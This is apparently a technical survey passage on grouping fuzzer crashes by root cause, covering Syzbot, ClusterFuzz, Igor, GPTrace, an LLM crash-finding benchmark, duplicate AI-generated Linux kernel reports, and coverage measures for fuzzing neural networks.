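Mu, Wu and colleagues, in *An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, give a reason to worry less about merging distinct bugs. They studied Syzbot, a Google system that continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel and groups crashes by type and by the function in which they occurred. When developers fix one of two merged bugs, Syzbot keeps fuzzing the repaired kernel, hits the other bug, and files new reports under the old title. For example, the title "memory leak in hub_event" covered several bugs in different drivers, and its reports kept arriving after the first fix.

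In that setting, merging two bugs into one group only delays the discovery of the second, as long as somebody fixes the first and the fuzzer triggers the second again. That may take weeks if the second bug is rare. In a one-off test, where someone runs the fuzzer once, counts the groups and writes up the result, the count misses the second bug.

Splitting one bug across several signatures can also lead to incomplete fixes, not just wasted time. Between 2017 and 2020, Syzbot grouped 3.24 million crash reports under 2,526 titles, all for bugs that developers later fixed. Mu and colleagues linked titles that the same patch had closed, checked the links by hand, and found 1,686 bugs. Of the titles, 47.1% had at least one duplicate. Bugs with duplicate titles took longer to close and occupied more developers. In some cases, developers who had seen only some of a bug's symptoms wrote a patch that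 fixed only part of it.

### More crashes without more bugs

Overcounting can distort comparisons between fuzzers because it can inflate their results unequally, as it did in the cxxfilt experiment. AFLFast found many more unique crashes than AFL. If the two fuzzers were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about once in ten billion experiments ($p = 10^{-10}$). But AFLFast found only slightly more bugs per run, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about once in fifteen experiments ($p = 0.066$), which just misses the usual threshold of one in twenty. AFLFast may still be a little better at finding bugs in this program, but the crash counts make the evidence for that look much stronger than it is.

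A likely explanation is that AFLFast concentrates on seeds that take rare paths. Its crashes should then reach the same bug by more varied routes, and each new route counts separately when crashes are grouped by coverage profile. Any search that rewards unusual edges has the same advantage when the score also counts unusual edges.

*SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer case from re-testing MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that make a program use up its memory. On three programs, MemLock found significantly more unique crashes than AFL. But when Schloegel and colleagues traced the crashes to their causes, using a developer's patch and manual analysis, they counted three bugs for MemLock and four for AFL. They suggest that MemLock's crash count is inflated because the fuzzer rewards inputs that produce deeper stacks of function calls, so one bug can produce many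 different crashes.

Scoring prompt searches by the number of differently worded successes would likewise favour whichever method was best at rewording one successful prompt.

### How far the cxxfilt result extends

Klees and colleagues studied one program and called it an important open question whether others would show the same pattern. In an earlier comparison, van Tonder and colleagues also found that both labels overcount, but they made their crashing inputs by mutating known ones, so their figures don't describe an ordinary fuzzing run.

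In *GPTrace*, Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025) presented a newer way of grouping crashes, which uses a language model's numerical representations of crash reports. For comparison, they also tested Crashwalk, which hashes the whole stack trace, on 14 targets with 50 known bugs and more than 300,000 crashing inputs.

| Target | Known bugs | Groups from stack hashing |
|---|---|---|
| x509 (security certificates) | 1 | 1 |
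| tiff2pdf (image converter) | 3 | 7 |
| char2svg (fonts) | 6 | 67 |
| exif (photo data) | 1 | 121 |
| xmllint (XML checker) | 8 | 825 |
| All 14 targets | 50 | 1,213 |

Overall, stack hashing produced about 24 groups per bug, and two thirds of the groups came from xmllint. The ratio ranged from 1 to 121 across targets, so no single correction factor could convert a number of groups into a number of bugs.

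Herter and colleagues also measured merging with a score called purity, which is the share of inputs in a group that came from the group's most common bug. They averaged these shares across groups, giving larger groups more weight. Crashwalk's purity averaged 98% across the targets and was below 100% on only two. This fits the results from the small programs above, where keeping more frames led to more splitting and less merging.

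However, a high purity score can hide the loss of a rare bug, because every input counts equally. If a tool put both of bug G's inputs in the wrong groups, the purity for cxxfilt would fall by 2 in 57,142, or less than 0.004 percentage points. A tester has to check each bug separately to find out whether a label loses any.

### ClusterFuzz's three frames

Google's ClusterFuzz, which runs the OSS-Fuzz service, labels crashes from many hundreds of projects. Its *Glossary* calls this label the "crash state" and defines it as a signature made from the stack trace and used to remove duplicates. An example report in Chromium's documentation shows a crash type, such as a buffer overflow, followed by a crash state of three stack frames.

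A maintainer confirmed the three-frame rule in *Unique bugs deduplicated into the same issue*, a discussion started by alexcrichton (2022). ClusterFuzz had merged two unrelated bugs in Wasmtime, a program written in Rust. In both cases, a check that two values were equal had failed. When such a check fails, Rust calls about ten of its own functions before the program stops, so the top of the stack looks much the same whatever went wrong. ClusterFuzz already skipped most of those functions. The text it extracted for the label was Rust's standard message for a failed comparison, which was identical for both bugs.

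The maintainers hesitated to split such crashes more finely, because other crashes with the same message might come from one bug, and splitting those would send developers more duplicate reports. alexcrichton instead changed Rust's fuzzing library so that every harness would add its own frame to the stack. A maintainer warned that if several harnesses in one project can reach the same bug, ClusterFuzz might now file a separate report for each harness.

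ClusterFuzz may group crashes even when their signatures differ slightly. Slides from the security conference OFFZONE describe it as comparing stacks by Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. That would make the grouping less sensitive to small differences, but it could also merge more bugs.

Some inputs crash a program only some of the time. According to *Fixing a bug*, ClusterFuzz gives these crashes low priority but still files a report if the same crash state appears very often. If it later finds an input that reliably produces that crash state, it replaces the old report with a new one.

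### Scoring language models by distinct crashes

Crash signatures are now also used to score language models. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark of 77 challenges from 43 open-source projects. In each challenge, a model receives the project's source code and a harness, and tries to write inputs that crash the program in as many different ways as possible.

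The benchmark's signature combines the error type with up to three function names. Sheng and colleagues remove stack frames that belong to the sanitizer, harness, fuzzer or system libraries, then take the first three distinct names that remain. For the small program with one bug, the signature would look something like `heap-use-after-free|show|layout|title`.

They run each input three times and count it only if all three runs crash with the same signature. This rule excludes some real bugs. In one example, an input made a group of functions call one another until the program ran out of stack space. The program stopped at a different point in the cycle each time, so the signature changed and the model received no credit.

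Three matching runs show that an input reliably produces a certain label, but not that the label stands for one bug. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the signature "favors stability over root-cause identification", because tracing every crash to its cause by hand would be impractical. If inputs can reach a bug by routes that differ in the three function names, the benchmark counts it more than once.

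To limit the effect, they count no more than three signatures per challenge. If a model finds $s_c$ signatures in challenge $c$, which has a difficulty rating $D_c$ from 1 to 5, its total score is

$$\sum_{c=1}^{77} \min(3, s_c) \cdot D_c.$$

The highest possible score is 579. The last column of the table shows what each model would have scored without the limit.

| Model | Challenges with any crash | Score | Score without the limit |
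|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 | 196 | 261 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 156 | 204 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 58 | 65 |

Removing the limit would add 65 points to Opus's score. Of these, 24 would come from a single challenge in the data library FlatBuffers, where Opus produced 11 signatures and the other two models produced none. Those signatures could come from 11 bugs or from one bug reached in 11 ways. The limit reduces the possible error but doesn't remove it, because one bug with three signatures still scores as much as three separate bugs, and a fourth real bug adds nothing to the score.

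The limit also hides differences that might be real. In one challenge from the PDF library PDFBox, Haiku found eight signatures, Sonnet seven and Opus four, and each received credit for three. It is unclear from the signatures whether Haiku found more bugs than the stronger models or only more ways of reaching the same ones.

The number of challenges in which a model caused any crash is safer to compare than the scores, because it doesn't depend on how the benchmark separates one bug from another. The three models rank in the same order on both measures, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between scores. But this count excludes anything a model finds after its first crash in a challenge.

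Checking crashes against fixes, as Klees and colleagues did, would give a better count, but only for bugs that somebody has already fixed. Sheng and colleagues planned to test whether models could trigger one known bug per challenge, but changed the design because the models kept finding other bugs.

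## Grouping crashes by root cause and spending human time on them

Stack hashes and coverage profiles can count one bug as several because a program can reach the same bug by many routes. Igor, a tool from 2021, tries to remove the unnecessary steps from each run before comparing it with others. GPTrace leaves the runs unchanged and uses a language model to measure how similar their crash reports are.

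### Shrinking each run before comparing it

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Igor*, reason that all inputs that trigger a bug must run some of the same code, and that the rest of each run is noise. Coverage-guided fuzzers add to the noise because they favour unusual routes. Igor therefore includes a fuzzer with the opposite goal, which looks for inputs that run as little code as possible and still crash. The whole process has six steps:

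1. Group the crashes by a hash of the entire stack, and keep at most 50 varied crashes from each group.
2. Shorten each input file with AFL's own tool for the purpose.
3. Mutate each crashing input for about 15 minutes. Keep a mutated version only if it still crashes and either skips an edge that was taken before, or takes some edges fewer times and none more often. At the end, choose the version that takes the fewest edges and crashes at the original location.
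4. Draw each run as a control-flow graph, with a point for every block and a line for every jump between blocks.
5. Score the similarity of every pair of graphs.
6. Cluster the crashes using those scores.

In the weekday function from the first section, "#Wednesday" goes from block A to B to C before it overflows the array. Without the "#", the run goes straight from A to C and still overflows, so Igor would keep the shorter run. AFL counted "#Wednesday" and "Wednesday" as two unique crashes, but they have the same graph after shrinking.

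The second step is not enough on its own, because a shorter file does not always produce a shorter run. On the PDF tool pdfimages, AFL's tool made the files 82% smaller on average, but 15% of the smaller files made the program take more edges than the original files did. The graph in the fourth step removes another kind of noise, because a run that repeats a loop 40 times has the same graph as one that repeats it 50 times.

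The clustering algorithm needs the number of groups as an input. Igor runs it with every number from 2 to 16 and picks the one with the best silhouette score, which is high when crashes lie close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. If the crashes have more than 20 different stacks, Igor clusters a second time. Because the range starts at 2, clustering can't assign all the crashes to a single bug, so Igor uses ordinary stack hashing whenever that gives fewer groups.

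Jiang and colleagues tested Igor on crashes from ten programs with 39 known bugs, and it produced 48 groups. That total understates the errors, because Igor made too many groups for some programs and too few for at least one. It made 14 groups for the eight bugs in xmllint, an XML checker, and eight groups for the five in char2svg, a font tool. But it made only two groups for the three bugs in the PDF converter pdftoppm, so someone reading one crash per group would have missed at least one bug.

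Shrinking did help. In one experiment on the image tool tiffcp, 842 crashes from four bugs formed nine groups before shrinking and four afterwards. Mutation could also have made an input trigger a different bug, so Jiang and colleagues checked all 5,535 shrunken inputs against the bugs' fixes and found that none had switched. The shrinking would take about 1,400 hours of processor time, less than 0.3% of what the fuzzers had used to find the crashes.

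Igor can misgroup crashes from rare bugs. When it had only three crashes from one tiffcp bug, it grouped them with another bug's crashes. If a crash location has fewer than ten crashes, Igor uses AFL's crash exploration mode, which produces variants of a known crash, to raise the number to at least 50. With 50 crashes, the tiffcp bug got its own group.

Igor also grouped together crashes from three separately fixed bugs in char2svg. The bugs involved six similar functions with the same faulty length check. The first patch repaired five of them, the second repaired the forgotten one ten days later, and the third corrected a flaw in the first patch. After reading the code, Jiang and colleagues counted these as one of the 39 bugs. That is reasonable, but it means Igor's output influenced the list of bugs used to evaluate it.

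### Scoring a grouping

Counting groups is a poor test, since a tool can produce the right number of groups with the wrong crashes in them. Researchers usually report purity, which measures merging, together with inverse purity, which measures splitting. Suppose there are $N$ crashes, let $L_i$ be the set of crashes from bug $i$, and let $C_j$ be the set of crashes in group $j$. Then

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_i |L_i \cap C_j|, \qquad \text{inverse purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j |L_i \cap C_j|.$$

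Purity counts the crashes caused by the most common bug in their group. Inverse purity counts the crashes that fall in whichever group contains the most crashes from their bug. Putting every crash in its own group gives perfect purity, and putting all crashes in one group gives perfect inverse purity, so neither score means much alone.

Suppose bug A has 90 crashes and bug B has 10. A tool puts 60 of A's crashes in one group and the other 30 in a second group with all 10 of B's. Purity is (60 + 30)/100 = 0.9. Inverse purity is (60 + 10)/100 = 0.7. A person who opens one random crash from the second group has only a one in four chance of seeing bug B.

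The F-measure combines the two concerns in one number. For each bug, it finds the group that fits best. The fit depends on precision, the share of the group that comes from the bug, and recall, the share of the bug's crashes that are in the group:

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

It then averages these values over the bugs, weighting each bug by its number of crashes. The table compares the grouping above with two alternatives.

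| Groups | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure | Chance of seeing bug B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 A; 30 A with 10 B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 25% |
| 90 A with 10 B | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 10% |
| 60 A; 30 A; 10 B | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 100% |

The last column assumes that someone opens one random crash from each group. By that standard the third grouping is best, since it reveals both bugs and wastes only one reading. But the second grouping, which doesn't separate the bugs, gets the highest F-measure. Bug B has only a tenth of the crashes, so merging them with bug A's barely lowers the score, while splitting bug A's crashes across groups lowers it a lot.

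These scores require only two labels for each failure, its group and its true cause, so a tester could use them on failing prompts as well as crashes. The same bias against rare failures would apply to prompts.

### Comparing crash reports with a language model

Herter and colleagues designed GPTrace to work with information that a fuzzer can easily collect. For each crash, it prepares three texts: the full stack trace, a copy without the functions' arguments, and AddressSanitizer's report without its own stack trace. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. GPTrace scales the three lists to the same length and adds them:

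$$v = \frac{v_{\text{full}}}{\|v_{\text{full}}\|} + \frac{v_{\text{short}}}{\|v_{\text{short}}\|} + \frac{v_{\text{report}}}{\|v_{\text{report}}\|}.$$

Adding the lists strengthens any feature that appears in more than one text. GPTrace gets 3,072 numbers per text from an OpenAI model but keeps only the first 64, because the model is trained to put the most important information first and clustering works better with shorter lists.

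GPTrace then uses density-based clustering, which finds regions where many crashes lie close together, separated by emptier regions. The number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance. A group can be as small as two crashes, and a crash that fits nowhere becomes its own group. The main setting is a distance below which crashes are always grouped together. GPTrace tries many values for this distance, keeps the groupings that are dense and stable, and picks the one with the fewest groups.

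Herter and colleagues compared GPTrace with Crashwalk's stack hashing, Igor and DeFault on the same 14 targets as before, with about 325,000 crashes from 50 bugs. DeFault looks for blocks of code that appear more often in crashing runs than in ordinary ones. The scores are percentages averaged over the targets.

| Method | Groups for 50 bugs | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
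| GPTrace | 75 | 98 | 94 | 94 |
| DeFault | 28 | 82 | 97 | 82 |
| Crashwalk | 1,213 | 98 | 69 | 76 |
| Igor | 40 | 78 | 83 | 72 |

GPTrace merges bugs about as rarely as stack hashing does, but makes a sixteenth as many groups. DeFault and Igor save reading time by putting different bugs in the same group. On several targets they made fewer groups than there were bugs, so someone opening one crash per group could have seen at most 34 of the 50 bugs with Igor and 25 with DeFault. DeFault's code is not public, so Herter and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description, and the original might do better.

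Igor scored far lower in Herter and colleagues' test than in its developers' test. On the nine targets that appear in both papers, its F-measure averages about 93 in the original results and 69 in the new ones. On char2svg it fell from 79 to 34. Herter and colleagues used Igor's published code and its recommended 15 minutes of shrinking, and they don't explain the difference. The two tests used somewhat different sets of crashes and bugs. Jiang and colleagues also advise checking Igor's groups by eye and clustering again if a group has visible gaps, and a person who knows the tool may do this better than its automatic rules. The original scores are a poor guide to what a new user should expect.

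GPTrace's score of 94 is uncertain in the same way, because it comes only from GPTrace's own team. All the targets are well-known C and C++ projects, so the language model may have learned about their bugs in training. Four of the 14 targets have only one bug, and GPTrace scored 100 on each.

GPTrace did worst on xmllint, with 22 groups for eight bugs and an F-measure of 68. Runs of xmllint are long and differ little from one bug to another. When Herter and colleagues left out the sanitizer's reports, GPTrace put every xmllint crash in a single group, and its F-measure rose to 74. On crashes from the audio tool sox reading WAV files, GPTrace hardly mixed any bugs but scored 71 because it split a common one. DeFault put all five bugs in one group and scored 93. Both results show the F-measure's bias, since the higher score went to a single group that would not help a developer tell the bugs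 apart.

On tiffcp, GPTrace made six groups for six bugs, but its purity was only 85%. Crashwalk, which groups crashes only when their stack traces match, made 12 groups with the same purity. Some of tiffcp's bugs must therefore produce matching traces, and a better language model cannot separate those crashes if the text doesn't show how they differ.

*FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen in firmware, the software built into devices. Two arrays lie close together in memory, each with its own overflow bug, and either overflow can overwrite the same stored function address. The device crashes only later, when it uses that address, so both bugs cause a crash in the same place. A sanitizer would stop the program at the overflow, but firmware usually runs without one.

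### Duplicate reports in the Linux kernel

Developers have to deal with any duplicates these tools fail to merge. In the Linux kernel study by Mu and colleagues, 47.1% of Syzbot's 2,526 titles were duplicates. About 60% of the bugs with duplicates had only two titles, but one bug had 45.

Developers often didn't know they were working on the same bug. For about a sixth of the bugs with duplicates, completely different maintainers handled each title. Closing one title also didn't close the others, and for 5% of these bugs, the last title stayed open more than 200 days after the first was closed.

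Five kernel specialists spent about 2,400 hours on 120 bugs to find out why Syzbot had missed the duplicates. They reproduced 109. In half of these, different inputs had reached the faulty code by different paths or in different circumstances. Other duplicates came from the timing of parallel tasks, from differences between kernel versions, or from the state of memory. In one bug, the kernel freed the memory for a device that was still in use. The sanitizer normally reported a use of freed memory, but if the kernel had already given that memory to something else, the sanitizer reported an access outside an array instead. Syzbot includes the error type in its titles, so it filed the same bug under two different titles.

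Mu and colleagues tried to remove these differences by running the test programs from two reports on the same kernel with the same sanitizer and checking whether the crashes then matched. For duplicates caused by different inputs, they compared the test programs themselves. Together these methods found 80% of the duplicate pairs and wrongly linked 0.01% of the others. Even at that error rate, they would wrongly link roughly 320 of the about 3.2 million pairs that the 2,526 titles form.

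### When many people run the same tools

In 2026, Linux kernel developers received duplicate bug reports that no fuzzer's grouping could have prevented, because they came from unconnected people. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, complained on 17 May that AI reports had made the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". In his announcement, quoted in LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*, he blamed "enormous duplication" by people who run the same tools and find the same things. Developers were spending their time forwarding reports or replying that a bug had been fixed weeks earlier.

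Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, had said in March that the list received five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports...* (2026). Most of the reports described real bugs but duplicated earlier ones, so better oracles would not have helped much.

The list was private, which made the duplication worse because people who couldn't see earlier reports couldn't tell that theirs was a repeat. Security teams usually keep reports secret until a fix is ready so that attackers can't use them. On 26 April, Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed changes to the reporting rules, explaining that the security team was getting far more messages than necessary because of automated reports. The version of Tarreau's AI rules that entered the kernel's documentation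 in May added 57 lines under the heading "Responsible use of AI to find bugs".

The new rules treat bugs found with AI as public because such findings "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers", as quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. If several researchers can find a bug with ordinary tools in the same week, an attacker probably can too, so keeping it secret gives little protection. Reporters must now write directly to the developers responsible for the code, keep the report short, and include an input that they have confirmed triggers the bug. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* gives as another reason for openness that a small private group is less likely to find the best fix, and adds that most reports to the security team were about ordinary bugs anyway.

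The change moves some deduplication work from maintainers to reporters, who can now search for earlier reports before sending their own. Reporters can still use computer time finding the same bugs, because nobody can assign each of them a different file, as Anthropic's researchers could with their agents.

If nearly every new report repeats an earlier one, the tools in use have probably found most of what they can currently find, by the reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimate. But the repeats are little evidence of what a different tool would find.

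### Language models that investigate crashes

A language model can run experiments on a crash as well as compare reports. *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching* (Green, Brown and Le Goues, 2026) describes STITCH, a system that fuzzes software libraries by combining calls to their functions in many different orders. Its triage agent receives a program that reproduces a crash. It removes lines, simplifies values, and recompiles and runs the result to see which parts the crash depends on. It then writes a report with a probable cause and a severity rating, and marks the crash as a duplicate if an earlier report has the same cause.

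The agent mostly rejects crashes caused by misuse of the library. On 33 benchmark libraries, it rejected 221 of 265 crashes. Green and colleagues removed duplicates from the rest by hand, which left 43 apparent bugs, and judged 30 of them (70%) to be real. PromeFuzz's triage rejected only 8 of 50 crashes, and 12% of its apparent bugs were judged real.

They then tried STITCH on 1,365 open-source projects, and it managed to set up about two thirds of them for fuzzing. The human part of the process was much smaller than the automatic part:

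| Stage | Reports |
|---|---|
| Written by the agent | 4,556 |
| Marked as duplicates | 1,185 |
| Rated as misuse or false alarms | 2,427 |
| Rated as security or stability problems | 944 |
| Reviewed by a person | 170 |
| Sent to developers | 131 |
| Fixed so far | 73 |
| Rejected by developers as invalid | 3 |

The low number of rejections is encouraging, but it covers only reports that people had checked and selected because they were confident in them. There is much less evidence about what the agent discarded. Green and colleagues saw no obvious real bugs among the crashes it rejected on the benchmark, but they do not report how many of its 1,185 "duplicate" labels were correct. Users would most want to know that figure, because a wrong "duplicate" label has the same effect as merging two bugs.

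Some cases have no clear answer for an agent to find. In the image library libjpeg-turbo, STITCH found that an option could let an attacker write outside the program's memory. The maintainers replied that the option was never meant for that use, and changed the documentation instead of the code. Green and colleagues then found several other projects that used the library that way.

An agent's explanation is also weaker evidence than a fix. *SoK: From Crash to Patch* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on kernel bugs and concludes that finding root causes still depends on experts, and that language models reasoning from a crash trace alone may invent an explanation. The cause can be far from the crash. Of the fixes for 6,946 Syzbot bugs, 10.3% changed code outside the directory where the kernel crashed.

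They also asked language models to repair 80 kernel crashes, chosen because the developers' own first fix had needed revision. The best of 13 set-ups fixed five. Two recent coding agents, using Claude Fable 5 and Codex 5.6, fixed three and four respectively. Most of the set-ups could not compile and test a patch, as a triage agent like STITCH's can, and results would be better on easier bugs. Still, the most reliable test for duplicates is whether one correct fix stops both crashes, and agents seldom produced a correct fix for bugs this hard.

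An agent's duplicate labels are therefore more useful for deciding which crashes to read first than for deciding which to delete. A person can check a random sample of the discarded crashes with modest effort. If they sampled 50 of the 1,185 and all were true duplicates, the error rate would probably be below 6%, though that could still mean up to about 70 lost crashes.

### Too many groups or too few

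GPTrace chooses fewer groups when the alternatives look about equally good. Herter and colleagues justify this by arguing that a bug hidden in another bug's group will probably crash the program again after developers fix the other bug. The same argument applied to Syzbot.

There is no such second chance in a one-off security review. With neural networks the second chance is less dependable, because further training after one failure may hide the others without removing them. In both cases it is safer to sort failures into too many groups than too few, up to the number people have time to read.

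A person reaches that limit quickly. At half an hour per group, reading one crash from each of GPTrace's 75 groups would take about a week of work. Crashwalk's 1,213 groups would take about 15 weeks, most of them spent on repeats. Once there are more groups than anyone will read, extra groups no longer protect rare bugs, because those bugs end up in the unread part of the list.

Herter and colleagues suggest that developers start with the largest groups, since GPTrace's surplus groups are mostly small and contain repeats. This finds common bugs quickly but leaves rare ones until last. In the cxxfilt experiment, one bug had only two crashing inputs out of more than 57,000, so even a perfect tool would have put it in one of the smallest groups. A reader with limited time could alternate between the largest unread group and the one least similar to anything read so far. GPTrace's distances would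 make the least similar group easy to find.

Reading several crashes from a large group also helps. In the group with 30 crashes from bug A and 10 from bug B, reading one random crash reveals B 25% of the time, while reading five reveals it 78% of the time. But if B were much rarer, with one crash in a group of 1,000, reading five would reveal it only 0.5% of the time, and a finer grouping would be a better use of the reader's time.

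## Building a coverage signal for a neural network and testing it

AFL keeps an input when its run takes an edge that no earlier run took, or repeats an edge in a way that no earlier run did. A fuzzer for neural networks needs a substitute for edges, and since 2017 researchers have tried to build one from the numbers inside the network.

Neural networks need a different coverage signal because ordinary code coverage reaches its maximum after very few inputs. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, whose tasks included recognising handwritten digits or photographs, steering cars, and detecting malicious PDFs or Android apps. These inputs executed every line of the Python code for all 15 networks, and for most of them a single input was enough.

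*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) points out that the software that runs a neural network contains branches, but most of them depend on the size of the matrices it multiplies, which the network's design fixes in advance. The software therefore takes much the same branches for a photograph of a car as for a photograph of a face.

### Counting units instead of lines

A network consists of layers of small computing units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and passes on the result, which is its activation. Pei and colleagues proposed counting the units that a set of tests has activated. Let $N$ be the set of units, $T$ the set of test inputs, $\text{out}(n, x)$ the activation of unit $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ a threshold. Neuron coverage is then

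$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

Imagine a network with four units, each of which detects one thing. Real units seldom correspond to objects so neatly.

| Input | Wheels | Red | Nose | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary face | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Clown with a red nose | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

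With a threshold of 0.5, the red car activates two of the four units, so coverage is 0.5. The face activates the other two, raising coverage to 1, and the clown adds no further coverage.

Pei and colleagues use a clown's red nose as an example of a rare input that ordinary testing would miss and that a network might mistake for a car. But a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage would discard the clown if it had already kept a red car and a face, because neuron coverage ignores which units are active together.

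### What DeepXplore found

DeepXplore gets its oracle by comparing several networks trained for the same task. If one self-driving system turns left and the others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong. DeepXplore starts from an input on which the networks agree and changes it in small steps, both to make one network disagree with the rest and to activate a unit that no test has activated yet.

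It doesn't have to guess at these steps as AFL does. A network's output changes smoothly with its input, so DeepXplore can calculate the gradient, which gives the small change to each pixel that raises a chosen number fastest. The number it tries to raise is

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is network $k$'s confidence that input $x$ belongs to its original class $c$, network $j$ is the one chosen to disagree, and $f_n(x)$ is the activation of the unit that DeepXplore tries to switch on. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each part counts. In one example, slightly darkening a photograph of a road made a driving network steer right, into the guardrail, instead of left.

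Pei and colleagues measured what the reward for coverage contributed by setting $\lambda_2$ to zero, which turns the reward off. They did this three times, each with 2,000 images of digits.

| Run | Disagreements, reward off | Disagreements, reward on | Average change to the image, off | Average change to the image, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
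| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

The reward produced fewer failures in every run. Pei and colleagues argue that the failures were more varied, and that a raw count is a poor measure because tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same cause. Fuzzing researchers reached the same conclusion about crash counts. But Pei and colleagues measured variety by how much the pixels changed from the starting image, and an image can change a lot and still fail for the same reason. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the 776 disagreements found with the reward in the first run included more distinct mistakes than the 871 found without it. The reward also raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

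Another of their measurements is better evidence that activations carry useful information. In a digit-recognising network with 268 units, an image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active units on average, while two images of different digits shared 46.

### Dividing each unit's range

A threshold records only whether a unit was on. Ma and colleagues proposed finer measures in 2018. One of them, k-multisection coverage, divides the range between the lowest and highest activation each unit reached on the training data into $k$ equal sections. Coverage is the share of sections, across all units, that the tests have hit. Another, boundary coverage, counts how often the tests push a unit below its lowest training value or above its highest. A stricter version counts only the values above the highest.

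The clown would add no coverage under any of these. Each of its four activations has already occurred in either the car or the face, so it hits no new section however finely the tester divides the ranges.

In 2023, Yuan, Pang and Wang published a measure called NLC that looks at units together. It uses covariance, which is large when two units rise and fall together or in opposition, and near zero when they vary independently. If $o_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, the covariance of units $i$ and $j$ is

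$$\varsigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(o_i - \mathbb{E}[o_i])(o_j - \mathbb{E}[o_j])\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the test inputs. For a layer of $m$ units, coverage is the average size of all these numbers, including each unit's covariance with itself:

$$\text{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} |\varsigma_{ij}|.$$

The network's total is the sum over its layers. There is no threshold to choose.

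For the car and the face, this comes to 0.170. Adding the clown lowers coverage to 0.126, even though the clown is a new combination of activations. With two inputs, the car units and the face units were perfectly negatively correlated. The clown breaks that pattern, and it matches the face on three of the four units, so the activations become less correlated and less spread out.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, use a single unit to show that adding tests can lower the variance. Two tests with activations of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more, with activations of 5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests.

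NLC's designers had noticed this and suggested ignoring any input that lowers the total, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If 10 and −10 come first, the total stays at 100 because the tester ignores 5 and −5. If 5 and −5 come first, the total starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 once 10 and −10 are added. To measure this effect, Kim and colleagues shuffled real sets of test images 20 times. Depending on the network, the highest and lowest totals differed by 0.8% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and by 7.5% to 10.4% on the larger photographs of ImageNet.

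Edge coverage is better in this respect. A given set of inputs always covers the same edges, and adding an input never removes any, although the order of inputs affects which ones AFL keeps, as it did with "Monday" and "Thursday". Edge coverage also has a maximum, though nobody can calculate exactly how much of it is reachable, whereas NLC can grow without limit. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, more than 89% of total NLC came from the network's last layer, so the total barely reflected the other layers.

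Kim and colleagues also dispute the assumption that a better measure should always give a higher score to a better-looking set of tests. Yuan and colleagues had treated images with small alterations that left the network's answer unchanged as weak tests. Kim and colleagues made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network and tried ordinary test images and altered ones on them. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faulty versions and the altered images exposed 46. The altered images were clearly not useless, though a difference of two is too small to show that they are better.

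### TensorFuzz and the distance between activations

Odena and Goodfellow took a simpler approach in TensorFuzz, which they describe as the first coverage-guided fuzzer for neural networks. It treats the activations from each run as a point in space and keeps an input if its point is more than a set distance $L$ from every stored point.

In the example above, the clown is 0.7 from the face and 1.5 from the car, so TensorFuzz would keep it with $L = 0.5$ but not with $L = 1$. A distance can therefore detect a new combination of familiar activations, which counting units one by one cannot do, but someone has to choose $L$ and which activations to compare. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by comparing only the last layer or the one before it.

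The rest of TensorFuzz follows the usual fuzzing loop. It picks an input from the corpus, with a strong preference for recent additions, and mutates it by adding noise to an image or by inserting, deleting or replacing a character of text. A separate check decides whether the run failed. AFL never adds a crashing input to its corpus in normal use, but TensorFuzz adds a failing input if it produces new activations.

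They tried it on three small targets.

| Target | Failure | TensorFuzz | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recogniser with unsafe arithmetic | A result that is not a valid number | Found in 10 of 10 runs | Found in 0 of 10 runs |
| Digit recogniser and a copy with less precise numbers | The two give different answers | Found for about 70% of starting images | None found |
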